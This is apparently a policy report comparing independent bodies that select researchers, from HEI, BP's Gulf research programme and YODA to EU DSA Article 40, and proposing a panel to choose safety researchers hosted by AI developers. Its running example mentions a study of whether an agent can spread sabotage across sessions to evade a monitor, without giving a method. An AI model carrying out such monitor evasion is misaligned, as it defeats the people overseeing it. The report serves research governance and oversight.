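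By its own count, the Health Effects Institute has funded more than 390 projects, which have led to over 275 reports and 2,500 journal articles. The EPA cited 38 HEI reports in its most recent scientific assessments of particulate matter, nitrogen oxides, sulfur oxides and ozone. In 2022 an HEI panel finished a review, partly funded by vehicle makers, of more than 350 studies on traffic pollution. The panel found strong enough evidence of harm from long-term exposure for HEI to call such pollution an important public health concern, a conclusion vehicle makers had little reason to hope for.

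HEI chose to highlight these achievements. They are evidence that its sponsors put up with bad news, but they don't show whether proposals that threaten the industry do worse than others of equal quality.

HEI's thorough procedures also take time. It can issue a call quickly when it has to, as it did in May 2020, two months after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic, but results can take years. Between April 2020 and March 2025, HEI started 48 studies and published 26 reports, with another 22 in review. Its energy programme awarded its first research grants in 2022 and had published none of its ten reports by March 2025. A similar wait for results would span several generations of AI models.

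HEI has an advantage that a panel for AI research would lack, because companies don't control access to what it studies. Its researchers can measure the air beside a road and compare it with people's health records without asking a carmaker for anything, so HEI only has to keep its funding free of the companies' control.

### BP's money in the Gulf of Mexico

BP was the sole funder of the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI) and had caused the problem it studied. After a 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig led to a massive oil spill from a BP well, the company committed $500 million over about ten years to research on the effects of such spills and better ways to deal with them. It awarded about $50 million of this in fast-track grants before signing the contract that governed the rest.

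BP's chief scientist, Ellen Williams, also asked Rita Colwell, a former director of the US National Science Foundation, to chair the research board that would select the research, according to GoMRI's *Research Board* page. *From Disaster to Understanding*, a history of the programme, describes it as a central premise that neither BP nor the governors of the Gulf states would influence which research won funding or what the researchers published.

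Under GoMRI's *Master Research Agreement* (2015), BP appointed ten of the board's 20 members. The Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a nonprofit whose members are the governors of the five Gulf states, appointed the other ten. All 20 needed recognised research credentials, and none could be a BP employee or a political appointee. They couldn't apply for the grants themselves, although their universities could. But BP and the Alliance could each remove their own appointees at any time, without giving a reason.

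The board had "sole, independent authority" to select projects and didn't have to consult BP or the Alliance. It used peer review modelled on the National Science Foundation's. Researchers could publish without BP's approval unless the contract's policy on intellectual property and publications required it.

BP kept more control over the questions. Each call for proposals needed approval from both BP and the Alliance before the board could issue it. The contract limited the research to five themes:

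- how oil and dispersants spread through the water;
- how they break down and interact with ecosystems;
- what they do to the environment, and how it recovers;
- technology for detecting, containing and cleaning up spills;
- the effects of spills on public health.

The board could change the five research themes only if BP agreed. It reworded the public health theme in 2013, and the new version explicitly covers behavioural and socioeconomic effects. None of the themes covers why the well failed or how oil companies manage safety. That omission is consistent with GoMRI's purpose, which was to study spills, but BP could have refused if the board had wanted to look into BP's safety culture.

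The voting rules also gave BP some potential influence. When the board couldn't reach consensus, a decision needed the votes of two-thirds of the members in office, or 14 of 20. BP's appointees couldn't pass anything alone, but any seven members could block a decision. If the board failed to agree on how to spend part of a year's budget, BP no longer had to distribute that part through GoMRI. After consulting the board, it could move the money to a later year or set up another process for spending it. This influence may never have mattered in practice, since BP's appointees were established scientists with their own reputations to protect.

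A contract that outsiders see as a promise of independence can still give the company some control. An early version of GoMRI's contract required researchers to get BP's written consent before accepting other funding that would bring any of the work under US freedom of information law. BP later agreed to waive the clause, according to a notice on GoMRI's *Master Research Agreement* page. GoMRI publishes the old versions of the contract alongside the current one, so anyone can see the clause and its removal.

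The same disaster led to a second research programme, which will run for 30 years. The National Academies are receiving $500 million for it under the agreements that resolved criminal charges against BP and Transocean, the rig's owner. The agreements stress the programme's independence in allocating the money. Its aims include making the oil system itself safer, which GoMRI's themes leave out. Because the settlement required the companies to pay, they were in a weaker position to set the agenda. An AI developer that funds a panel voluntarily is in a position more like BP's in 2010 than BP's after the settlement.

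### Yale's decisions on company trial data

The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project decides who may use data that a company already holds, so its task is closer to deciding who gets access at an AI developer. Companies that test drugs and medical devices keep detailed records on each patient. Outside researchers want these records so they can check published results, combine data from different trials or study new questions.

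YODA began in 2011 with Medtronic, which makes medical devices. Medtronic let two independent teams analyse all its trials of a product that stimulates bone growth, then opened the data to other researchers. Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014. The drug company had been looking for an independent organisation to handle requests (Future of Privacy Forum, 2023). Johnson & Johnson therefore chose who would select the researchers, and its contract with Yale is voluntary.

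YODA insists on having the final say over the criteria, the process and every request. The companies have paid the whole cost, so researchers get the data free. YODA sets no themes and issues no calls for proposals, so researchers propose their own questions. Reviewers don't see who the applicants are or who funds them. They check that the scientific purpose is clear, that the work would add to general knowledge and that the data could answer the question.

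The company can comment on each request, also without knowing who made it. It reports whether the data are ready to share and whether it is doing a similar study. YODA publishes this assessment and passes it on to the researcher, but doesn't refuse requests because of duplication. Under a rule like this, a host that wanted to turn down the postdoc's monitor study because its staff had already run the tests would have to say so publicly, and the postdoc could go ahead anyway.

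*Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened to the first 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's data. Several of the paper's authors worked for the two companies. By August 2018, YODA had approved 90 requests, rejected none and was still reviewing two. The other eight had been withdrawn or closed, mostly because the data didn't suit the question or the researcher needed to download the data. YODA had asked for revisions to 36 of the 100 requests.

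YODA's lack of rejections could mean that it is generous, that its standards are low, or that researchers with unwelcome questions don't apply. The last explanation is not very convincing, since 24 of the 100 requests aimed to validate earlier studies, which could embarrass a company. The low bar is probably deliberate, because YODA shares copies of data and approving one project doesn't take a place from another.

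Most refusals came before anyone made a formal request. By August 2018, researchers had asked about 207 trials that weren't on YODA's public list, of which 124 could be made available and 83 could not. The table gives the reasons, and more than one evidently applied to some trials.

| Why a trial was unavailable | Trials |
|---|---|
| Still running, or finished less than 18 months earlier | 26 |
| Outside the agreed scope, such as early trials on healthy volunteers | 25 |
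| Regulators had not yet approved the product | 17 |
| A partner company had not agreed to share | 11 |
| Documents not in English | 5 |
| Researcher had to ask a partner company | 2 |
| Could not be converted to electronic form | 1 |

Most of these reasons are sensible, but together they made 40% of the trials unavailable, and the approval rate for formal requests doesn't reflect this. Excluding recent trials and unapproved products also means outsiders usually can't examine a drug while its maker is still deciding how to present the results. The equivalent for AI would be a panel that could approve any study of last year's models but no study of the model the developer was about to release.

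Access didn't guarantee results either. Of the 82 approved projects that had received data by August 2018, 11 had led to a publication and 19 had stopped because the researchers lacked time or couldn't manage the statistics on the company's secure platform. Ross and colleagues report that users found the platform hard to navigate and that it sometimes closed and lost their work. The record has improved since then. Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA* (2024) counts 433 approved proposals and 154 publications. Across all the companies, 166 projects had led to 215 publications by January 2026, according to a guide from the Yale School of Public Health.

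YODA is the best existing example of a company handing over individual decisions about access, but sharing trial data is easier than hosting researchers. Trial data don't change while someone studies them, and once the company has removed patients' names, it can share the same files repeatedly. But the monitor the postdoc wants to test is a live system that the developer keeps modifying.

### Social Science One and the data that didn't arrive

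Social Science One tried to do for Facebook what YODA does for drug companies. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded it in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Under their plan, a commission of academics would learn what data Facebook held and agree with the company on what to release. The nonprofit Social Science Research Council would run the peer review. Several foundations with different political leanings would pay for the research, and Facebook would have no veto over the projects or the findings. Members of Social Science One later formed most of the academic team for the 2020 election study.

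The selection worked, and in April 2019 the Council announced the first grants, which went to some 60 researchers at 30 institutions. The researchers were supposed to study data on the web links that people shared on Facebook, including who had seen and clicked on them.

But Facebook didn't deliver the full dataset on time. Its lawyers and engineers worried that researchers could identify individual users, and the company struggled to find a way to prevent this. In the summer of 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. That December, the academics who led the project's committees complained publicly that most of the promised data were still missing.

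Facebook finally released a large dataset in February 2020, covering about 38 million links. To protect users' privacy, it had added random noise to the figures, which made small effects harder to detect. In September 2021 the company admitted that the data also left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it couldn't determine. Researchers had to check or redo analyses they had spent more than a year on.

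Facebook may well have acted in good faith throughout. Its privacy concerns were real, particularly after Cambridge Analytica, and the missing users look like a mistake. But the reason made little difference to the researchers. They had won an independent competition for data that only Facebook could supply, and nobody could force it to do so. Persily later argued for a law requiring platforms to share data with researchers.

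### Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union has such a law in Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers get non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million users in the EU. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that access used to depend on what the platforms volunteered. Now independent authorities appointed by each member state assess the applications.

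Researchers design their own projects, but the projects must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but no funding. Applicants must be free of commercial interests, show that they need the data, and meet strict security standards. They can apply through the authority in their own country, but the authority in the country where the platform is based makes the decision. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland.

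If the Irish regulator approves an application, it sends the company a "reasoned request". The Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009) then requires the company to provide access. The company can suggest how to share the data, but the regulator doesn't have to follow its suggestions. According to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the company can also ask for changes to the request, go to mediation or appeal. It can therefore contest and delay a project, but it doesn't make the final decision.

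The process has been slow to give researchers any access. Applications opened on 28 October 2025, and Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying that day. With a colleague, they wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included records that a company might be reluctant to share, such as content that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines on enforcing its rules.

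The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed five of the seven criteria. The researchers worked full-time at Dutch universities, but their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority, so they hadn't proved that they qualified. The regulator also asked for more information about their commercial independence, their data security, their reasons for needing the data, and what they would publish.

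Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the refusal. They had treated the application like a request for a research grant, when it was a legal procedure that required help from their universities' lawyers and security staff. They had also applied before the regulators published much of their guidance. Nothing in their account suggests that TikTok influenced the decision. The refusal is unusually informative because they could publish the regulator's reasons alongside a description of what they had asked for, which applicants turned down by AI developers can rarely do.

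Authorities across the EU had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a conference talk that none had succeeded by mid-September, as Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine*. Weller described the national authorities as major gatekeepers that question researchers over several rounds before considering approval.

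YODA, a voluntary scheme, approved 90 of its first 100 requests, while regulators applying Article 40, which can compel companies to share data, approved none in almost a year. The regulators have reason to be careful, because Article 40 is new and social media data may expose people who never agreed to take part in research. They also expect legal challenges, so they have to write decisions that could survive an appeal, whereas YODA deals with a company that has already agreed to share. However, Johnson & Johnson chose which trials to include in YODA, and a platform can't limit Article 40 in that way.

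Article 40 now applies to at least one AI developer. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. The law has no category for AI chatbots, but ChatGPT could be listed as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI must therefore give data to researchers a regulator has approved, even if it dislikes their questions. A study of whether ChatGPT makes teenagers emotionally dependent might qualify, since risks to minors count as systemic. Developers have supported little research on that subject.

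The postdoc's monitor study would be harder to fit under the law because it concerns AI agents on the company's own machines, not a public search engine, and needs a test environment as well as data. A regulator might connect it to systemic risk, but nobody has yet tested how far the law extends. The law also doesn't cover developers whose products aren't on the list.

### Two funds for AI safety research

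In AI safety, independent bodies that choose researchers have so far mainly given them funding. The largest example with developers' backing is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. It funds research on how to keep advanced AI systems under control and acting as intended. Its first supporters included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business, charities and the Canadian government's AI safety institute.

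OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. The UK government announced the first 60 grants at the same time. The Institute runs the competition with help from outside experts and wrote the research agenda that applicants respond to. OpenAI said its money would pay for more of the projects the existing process had chosen and would not affect the choice.

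This arrangement resembles HEI's because a government body separates the companies from the researchers. A developer can't veto a grant, though it can stop contributing. The agenda covers only technical work on alignment and control, which the developers also favour, so the fund is unlikely to do much about the shortage of research on companies' own safety practices.

Successful applicants can get money, computing power, and advice from the Institute's researchers, but not a right to use a developer's unreleased models or internal systems. The Institute has tested some models before their release under voluntary agreements with the companies, though grantees don't share that access. The postdoc could win funding to attack a monitor built from an open model and would still need the developer's permission to attack the monitor it actually uses.

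The AI Safety Fund is closer to the industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded that year. They and several philanthropists pledged more than $10 million for independent research, at first mainly on ways to test the most capable models. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund with advice from a committee that included outside experts and people from AI companies.

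Meridian closed in 2025 and the Forum took over the fund, so the developers' own association now manages money meant for independent research on their products. Outside experts can still judge the proposals fairly, but an organisation that answers to the companies chooses those experts and decides which topics to announce. The fund's later calls have covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents, which are all important but are also on the developers' own lists of priorities.

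Like the Alignment Project and the Simons Foundation's programme for mathematicians, the fund gives grants but no right to internal access. A researcher who can do the work with public models may be better off with one of these funds than with a host, since she can choose a critical topic without worrying about a mentor. But if she needs something only the developer has, she is in the same position as the Social Science One grantees, who had independent awards but no way to make the company cooperate.

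The table puts the five questions to each body.

| Body | Who appoints the selectors | Who pays | Who writes the call | What the company can refuse | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | A board that the EPA and industry sponsors agree on | EPA and vehicle makers, in balance | Research committee; sponsors comment on drafts | Board members and renewal of its funding, but no individual study | More than 390 projects, some with findings unwelcome to industry; slow |
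| Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative | BP and the Gulf states' alliance, ten each | BP | Research board; BP and the alliance must approve | The call and any new theme, but no individual project | Board chose projects alone; BP waived a clause on freedom of information |
| Yale Open Data Access Project | Yale, which the company chose | Companies | Nobody; researchers propose | Trials outside the agreed scope | 90 of first 100 requests approved, none rejected; 83 of 207 unlisted trials unavailable |
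| Social Science One | Academic founders and a nonprofit council | Foundations | Academics, after agreeing on the data with Facebook | No project, but in practice the data | Grants awarded on schedule; data late and incomplete |
| Article 40 | EU member states | Researchers find their own funding | Nobody; researchers propose within the law's list of risks | Nothing outright; it can seek changes or appeal | 49 applications by May 2026; none approved by mid-September |
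| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute | Governments, charities and developers | UK AI Security Institute | Further contributions, and any internal access | 60 grants in the first round; money, computing power and advice |
| AI Safety Fund | At first a nonprofit; since 2025 the Frontier Model Forum | Developers and philanthropists | The fund's managers | Further contributions, and any internal access | More than $10 million pledged; money only |

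## How an independent panel for hosted safety researchers could work

None of these bodies both chooses researchers independently and gives them a place inside an AI developer. Several published proposals cover part of this. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) recommends that policymakers set up an independently run access programme. Longpre and colleagues want developers to let universities, government bodies or civil society groups approve researchers. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) sketches a review board for requests to study AI models.

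These proposals cover access to models and data, but not who would supervise visiting researchers or pay their stipends. The procedure below combines these proposals with rules from other fields. Rules without a named source are new, and their numbers are illustrative. The procedure assumes that one developer hosts 12 researchers per round, runs two rounds a year, and has agreed by contract to accept a panel's choices.

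### Appointing and paying for the panel

A host that appoints the panel can choose people who share its preferences. If it can also dismiss them, as BP could dismiss its half of the Gulf research board, members have a reason to please it. Liang and colleagues want members from universities, industry and civil society. They expect that the public would not trust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without any developers could lose touch with reality.

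A panel of twelve voting members could meet both concerns, with a scientific academy, a public research funder and a coalition of consumer groups each appointing four. The host would send a non-voting adviser. Members would serve a single three-year term, and four would leave each year. Only the other members could remove someone, and only for misconduct. The appointing bodies have preferences too. An academy might send four eminent computer scientists, for example, so the contract should require some members from computer security, statistics and social science.

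The host could also cancel the next round if it disliked the results of the first. At Anthropic's advertised rates, a fellow costs about $125,000 for four months, so a round of 12 fellows costs $1.5 million and six rounds over three years cost $9 million. The host would deposit that sum, plus the panel's expenses, with an independent foundation before the first call. If the host later stopped cooperating, the foundation would spend the remaining money on the same kind of research using openly available models, so the host would save nothing by withdrawing.

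Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, discuss ways to further separate funding from the developers. They write about outside audits of AI developers, and some of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits. An industry-wide levy could fund the auditors, or a regulator could manage a common fund. They don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

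### Writing the call

Researchers may never apply to study a topic that the call for applications leaves out. Harrington and Vermeulen note that OpenAI and Cohere list preferred research areas in their access programmes, which may influence what researchers propose. Under Liang and colleagues' plan, the developer writes the call and describes the research it considers most important. Here, the panel would write the call and invite any question about the safety of the host's systems or the host's safety practices. The host could list its own priorities in an annex.

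Eligibility rules can also exclude critics. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that the EU's usual definition of a research organisation may leave out people whose employers also do advocacy. The panel can avoid this by judging the proposal and asking applicants to disclose their employers.

Applicants also need to know what they can ask for. In the Facebook election study, one academic learned only after a paper was accepted that Meta could have supplied some useful data. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) sets out the plan behind Social Science One, whose commission was meant to find out what data a company held. Social Science One explains that the commission's members give up publishing, while outside academics keep complete freedom to publish. Companies had found it hard to promise one person both full access and that freedom.

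Two panel members could write a public inventory of the host's logs, test environments and safeguards, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A postdoc who wanted to attack the host's monitor would then know which records existed before she designed her study. The quality of the inventory would depend on what the host showed the two members, so they should also be able to interview staff.

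### Conflicts of interest in a small field

A common objection to independent panels is that most people who know the subject have ties to developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that many experts hold shares in these companies. They estimate that the organisations dedicated to evaluating the most capable AI systems employ only a few hundred people full-time. Their rules for auditors try to use this small pool without ignoring the conflicts:

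- a lead auditor may not hold shares directly in the company under audit, and everyone else on the audit must disclose theirs;
- people moving between auditors and developers, in either direction, must wait for a cooling-off period;
- a public register lists auditors' affiliations and financial stakes;
- where a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent employee may do a narrow technical job under someone else's lead.

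A selection panel can be stricter than the auditing profession because it needs only four new members a year. Much of the expertise it needs also exists outside AI. A professor of computer security, for example, can judge whether 200 attacks would give a fair estimate of a monitor's miss rate. If the panel gets stuck on a technical point, it can send a written question to an expert with ties and publish the answer.

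Voting members would hold no shares in any frontier developer, including the host's competitors, because someone with a stake in a rival might want to embarrass the host. They would take no money from the host in the two years before or after their term. The ban after the term matters because reviewers, like fellows, can hope for a job with the host, but the panel will lose some good candidates because of it.

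### Scoring proposals and hearing the host

Liang and colleagues suggest that proposals be two or three pages long and that each have at least three reviewers. The panel could follow both rules and ask whether the question matters, whether the method could answer it, and whether the result would be useful whatever the answer turned out to be.

Reviewers would score proposals without seeing names or publications, because rewarding long publication lists could reinforce a company's earlier choices, as the simulations of merit-based funding showed. Reviewers might also call a project "infeasible" when they mean it is unwelcome. To make this detectable, two people who don't score proposals would label each one as critical or not before the host sees any of them. Anyone could then compare the two groups' pass rates, using labels that were fixed before the outcome was known.

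Proposals that pass a fixed quality bar would go into a lottery. The British Academy is trialling this method for its Small Research Grants, with its fellows checking which applications meet the standard. The Academy wanted a simpler, more transparent process that was less work for assessors. Around 60% of applicants pass the quality check, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. The British Academy's *Annual Report 2024 25* describes more diverse applicants and winners, and an extension of the trial to 2028 to study the longer-term results of the research.

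A lottery keeps the reviewers' finer preferences and the host's lobbying out of the final choice. It also gives a brilliant proposal the same odds as an adequate one, which many applicants will resent. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) examines participants' views of a similar trial, and its title suggests that opinion was sharply divided. The panel can reduce the unfairness by setting a high bar for entry, but a very high bar brings back the fine judgements that the lottery was meant to avoid.

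Once the panel has scored the proposals, the host would comment on matters of fact. It might explain that a system no longer exists, that its staff have run a similar test, or that the work would take an engineer two months. Liang and colleagues go further by making the developer one of the reviewers and giving it the final decision. The developer could overrule the board, but the public would know that it had. A host with a vote could block a borderline proposal by scoring it low, so in this design the host would only comment. The applicant could reply, and the panel would publish the comments and the reply with any sensitive details removed.

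Showing proposals to the host creates another problem, since engineers who read the postdoc's plan could fix the weaknesses she means to test. The fixes would be good for safety but would spoil her measurement. She could put the specific attacks in a sealed annex for the reviewers, and the host would keep a dated list of changes to the monitor. Brundage and colleagues similarly want test environments in which the company can't watch or influence an auditor's tests.

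### A veto for security, with an appeal

Some projects are too dangerous to run, so the host needs a way to refuse them. But the host could start citing "security" to refuse any project that might embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise not to limit research just because it may be against the company's interests. A rule on vetoes can help enforce that promise.

The host would have ten working days to object, and silence would count as consent. To object, it would have to describe the harm it feared and any modified version of the project it would accept. It could not veto a project because the project duplicated other work or because it was short of supervisors. Refusing to clear the researcher after a background check would also count as a veto, because otherwise the host could avoid a project by rejecting the person.

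An applicant could appeal to an outside security specialist. The appointing bodies would nominate the specialist, the host would clear them in advance, and the foundation would pay them. The specialist would see the confidential evidence and decide within another ten working days. The host could try to clear only friendly specialists, so it would have to give the appointing bodies a reason for rejecting any nominee.

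A host might lose the appeal and still refuse to comply. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration when auditors and companies disagree. They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if a company withholds access without adequate justification. The panel could at least publish the host's refusal.

The host would make any vetoes before the lottery. If it could veto after the draw, it could object only to the winning projects that were critical of it. Outsiders can also learn more from its decisions on 40 eligible proposals than on 12 winners.

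### One round in numbers

Suppose 120 people apply, and 30 of their proposals are critical. The panel approves a third of the critical proposals and a third of the others, which leaves 40 proposals, 10 of them critical. If the host vetoes nothing, the lottery for 12 places selects 3 critical projects on average (12 × 10/40).

A fair draw can still leave out all ten. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are about 5.59 billion ways to choose 12 proposals from 40, and about 86.5 million of them use only the 30 uncritical ones. The chance of getting no critical project is therefore

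C(30, 12) / C(40, 12) ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5%.

With two rounds a year, this would happen about once in 32 years.

Now suppose that the host first vetoes five of the 40, and four of those five are critical. If it had picked five at random, the chance of hitting at least four critical proposals would be

[C(10, 4) × C(30, 1) + C(10, 5)] / C(40, 5) = (6,300 + 252) / 658,008 ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

The first term is the number of ways to veto four critical proposals and one other, and the second is the number of ways to veto five critical ones. The table shows both groups at each stage of the round.

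| Stage | Critical | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 30 | 90 |
| Passed the quality bar | 10 | 30 |
| Left after the vetoes | 6 | 29 |
| Average number among the 12 winners | 2.1 | 9.9 |

The vetoes reduce the average number of critical projects in the round by almost one. They also raise the chance of a draw with no critical projects from 1.5% to about 6%.

If random vetoes would produce a pattern only 1% of the time, that is a good reason to open an inquiry, but it doesn't prove bad faith. The 1% is not the chance that the host is innocent. A conscientious host would veto dangerous projects rather than random ones, and projects critical of the host may need internal access more often than others.

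Suppose that 12 of the 40 proposals need internal access and eight of those are critical. If only these 12 could raise a security problem and the host vetoed five of them at random, at least four of the five would be critical 42% of the time (336/792), so the same five vetoes would look ordinary. Unusual patterns also turn up by chance over many rounds. If the host vetoed five of all 40 proposals at random in each of 20 rounds, the chance of at least one pattern this lopsided would be about 18%.

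The inquiry would have to examine the host's reasons for the refusal. Someone with clearance could check whether the host had allowed projects that weren't critical of it but needed the same access and carried similar risks. If the host had let one visitor read the monitor's logs to make the monitor faster, it would need a good explanation for refusing the postdoc the same logs.

The panel should set the threshold for an inquiry before the first round, perhaps at 2%. Random vetoes would include at least three critical proposals out of five about 9% of the time, so that result in a single round would not trigger an inquiry. But if the host vetoed three out of five in two consecutive rounds, the chance of at least six out of ten would be only 1.4%, so the panel should keep a running total. Repeated checks also produce more false alarms, which is tolerable if an inquiry begins with a private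 request for more detail. A running total will not expose a host that uses a single veto on the study it fears most, so that applicant has to rely on the appeal.

### Finding a mentor and publishing the record

A project that isn't vetoed and wins a place still needs help from the host's staff. Unwilling mentors can make it fail by answering slowly or never mentioning a useful record. If 30% of critical projects failed for lack of help, the average of 2.1 in the example would fall to about 1.4, even with no further vetoes.

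The host would name at least 12 mentors and reserve their time before the call opened. After the lottery, mentors and researchers would rank each other, and the panel's staff would match them. If no mentor had agreed to take a project within two weeks, forcing an unwilling one to do it would not help, so an outside scientist would supervise the project and the host would supply an engineer for a fixed number of hours a week.

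The engineer could be unhelpful too. Researchers would report missed meetings and missing data to the panel each month, and the foundation would extend a project by the length of any delay the host caused, so stalling would prolong the stay of a researcher the host doesn't want. This guards against delay better than against withholding information, because the postdoc can't report that a log is missing if she doesn't know it exists. The panel's inventory should help with this, though less than an engineer who wants the study to succeed.

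The last step is to publish a record of each round. It would list the number of critical and other proposals at every stage, the reason for each veto, the result of each appeal, and any project that failed to find a mentor. Later entries would show which projects finished and which led to papers. Liang and colleagues recommend openness by default, with confidentiality only for compelling reasons.

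Rejected applicants may have reasons to stay anonymous. In a small field, colleagues could identify someone from a one-line description of her idea, and a future employer might hold it against her. The panel would name applicants only with their consent and could combine the descriptions from two rounds. It would publish the numbers after every round, because a host could otherwise use applicants' privacy to hide its refusals.

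### How a researcher's task differs from an auditor's

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information. Many of the same access rules would suit hosted researchers, and they partly address the objection that a panel would let secrets leak.

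Under these rules, auditors might work on the company's premises, on devices that it monitors, or in a clean room, an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information. They would sign confidentiality agreements and face liability or professional penalties for breaching them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that independent boards decide who may enter clean rooms, so that access doesn't depend on whom the company likes.

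Harrington and Vermeulen describe a more cautious method from OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The outsider writes code using a mock system and mock data, the developer runs the code on the real system, and the outsider receives the results. Without seeing the monitor's code, the postdoc could count how many of her attacks got through, but she would find it harder to learn why they worked. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested OpenMined's software, though only on small systems that were not in regular use.

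A panel doesn't greatly increase the risk of leaks, since a fellow sees the same secrets whoever chooses her. The added risk comes from the reviewers who read proposals and the specialists who hear appeals. A host may reasonably worry that someone it didn't choose will feel less loyal to it. Under Longpre and colleagues' plan, the organisation that approves a researcher would be responsible for any misuse of the access. It would therefore have a reason to check people carefully, but also a reason to avoid risky projects.

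The postdoc's work differs from an auditor's. An auditor might use criteria fixed in advance to test a company's claim that its monitor checks every session in which an agent runs code. The postdoc wants to know whether a monitor that checks every session can still miss sabotage spread across several of them. She may have to invent her method, and she may find nothing.

An auditor can also give the company's board a full report and publish only a summary. Some audit methods should stay private so that companies can't prepare for them. But if the postdoc keeps her method private, other researchers can't repeat or build on her study. When a company refuses access, an auditor can report the refusal and draw an adverse inference, while a researcher is left without a paper. The panel would report some of these refusals for her in its record of vetoes.

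Auditors have a financial reason to please a company that might hire them again, and fellows who hope for a job with their host have a similar incentive. Banning fellows from joining the host for a year would weaken that incentive, but it would also discourage newcomers who want such a job, often for good reasons. A milder rule would forbid the host from discussing employment with a fellow until she had submitted her paper.

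Neither audits nor hosted research can replace the other. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months, at the second of their four levels of assurance, might cost $1 million or more. A round of 12 fellows would cost about $1.5 million and answer 12 questions, but no one would examine the company as a whole.

### Weaker and stronger versions

A developer could adopt part of this procedure without letting the panel fill every place. The table compares four versions, each starting with the same 40 eligible proposals before any vetoes.

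| Version | Who chooses | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish rejection figures | Host | Outsiders can compare refusal rates | Host labels the proposals and keeps every decision |
| Reserve four of 12 places | Panel draws four, host picks eight | One critical project on average from the panel's places | The panel's places include none in 30% of rounds |
| Panel for all 12 places | Panel | Three critical projects on average | Depends on the host's continued cooperation |
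| Selection by a regulator | Public authority | Host can't simply leave | Slow, and can't compel good mentoring |

Publishing figures takes little work, and a host could start with its next cohort. Longpre and colleagues suggest something similar for companies that won't share control: they would publish their selection criteria, answer by a deadline and give every applicant a reason for the decision. The research community could then put pressure on a company that refused good projects. But applicants who expect a refusal would still stay away, and the company would decide which refusals to call critical.

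Reserving even a few places for the panel would help show whether the host avoids critical projects. If the panel draws its four projects first, the host then picks eight from the remaining 36, of which nine are critical on average. A host that ignored whether projects were critical would choose two of them on average. It would choose none about 7% of the time, and none in two consecutive rounds about 0.5% of the time. Checking the host's choices against these rates would come close to the comparison that research on agenda bias has lacked. It would also give a host that believes it already chooses fairly an inexpensive way to show it.

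Newcomers often need a mentor's ideas, so a host could keep its ordinary fellowship for them and let the panel choose everyone in a separate programme for experienced researchers. The separate programme would need comparable money and access, or the host could use it to sideline its critics.

A regulator could make participation compulsory, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for data from large platforms. Almost a year after applications opened under that law, none had been approved, so a legal requirement doesn't guarantee that research happens. A government may also have its own reasons to avoid bad news, for example if it wants a national developer to beat foreign rivals. To limit this risk in auditing, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members of the body that oversees auditors.

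### Delay, and a host that leaves

The panel would need about ten weeks from the close of applications: four for scoring, two for the host's comments and vetoes, two for appeals, and two for the lottery and matching. OpenAI allowed almost 12 weeks between closing applications for its safety fellowship and notifying successful applicants, so the panel's timetable is reasonable if its members have the time.

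With three reviewers for each of 120 proposals, the 12 members would write 360 reviews, or 30 each. At 45 minutes a review, that is 22.5 hours per member. The load could grow, as it did at the British Academy, which received over 1,100 applications in its most recent round, compared with about 600 before it introduced the lottery. A similar rise would give each panel member 55 reviews, and the panel would have to recruit outside reviewers or miss its deadlines.

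Some questions, such as whether a newly released model evades an existing monitor, can't wait ten weeks. The panel could reserve one place in each round for urgent work and let three members fill it within a week, subject to the same veto. It should report these choices separately, because members could use the fast route to favour friends.

Stopping a voluntary host from leaving is harder. The contract could require a year's notice and oblige the host to let current researchers finish and publish. The foundation would keep the money already on deposit. If several developers shared a panel, one that left would stand out, and the panel would survive. Governments could also make participation a condition of buying a developer's services, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. But a host that expected a very damaging finding might still choose to leave, and only a law could prevent that.

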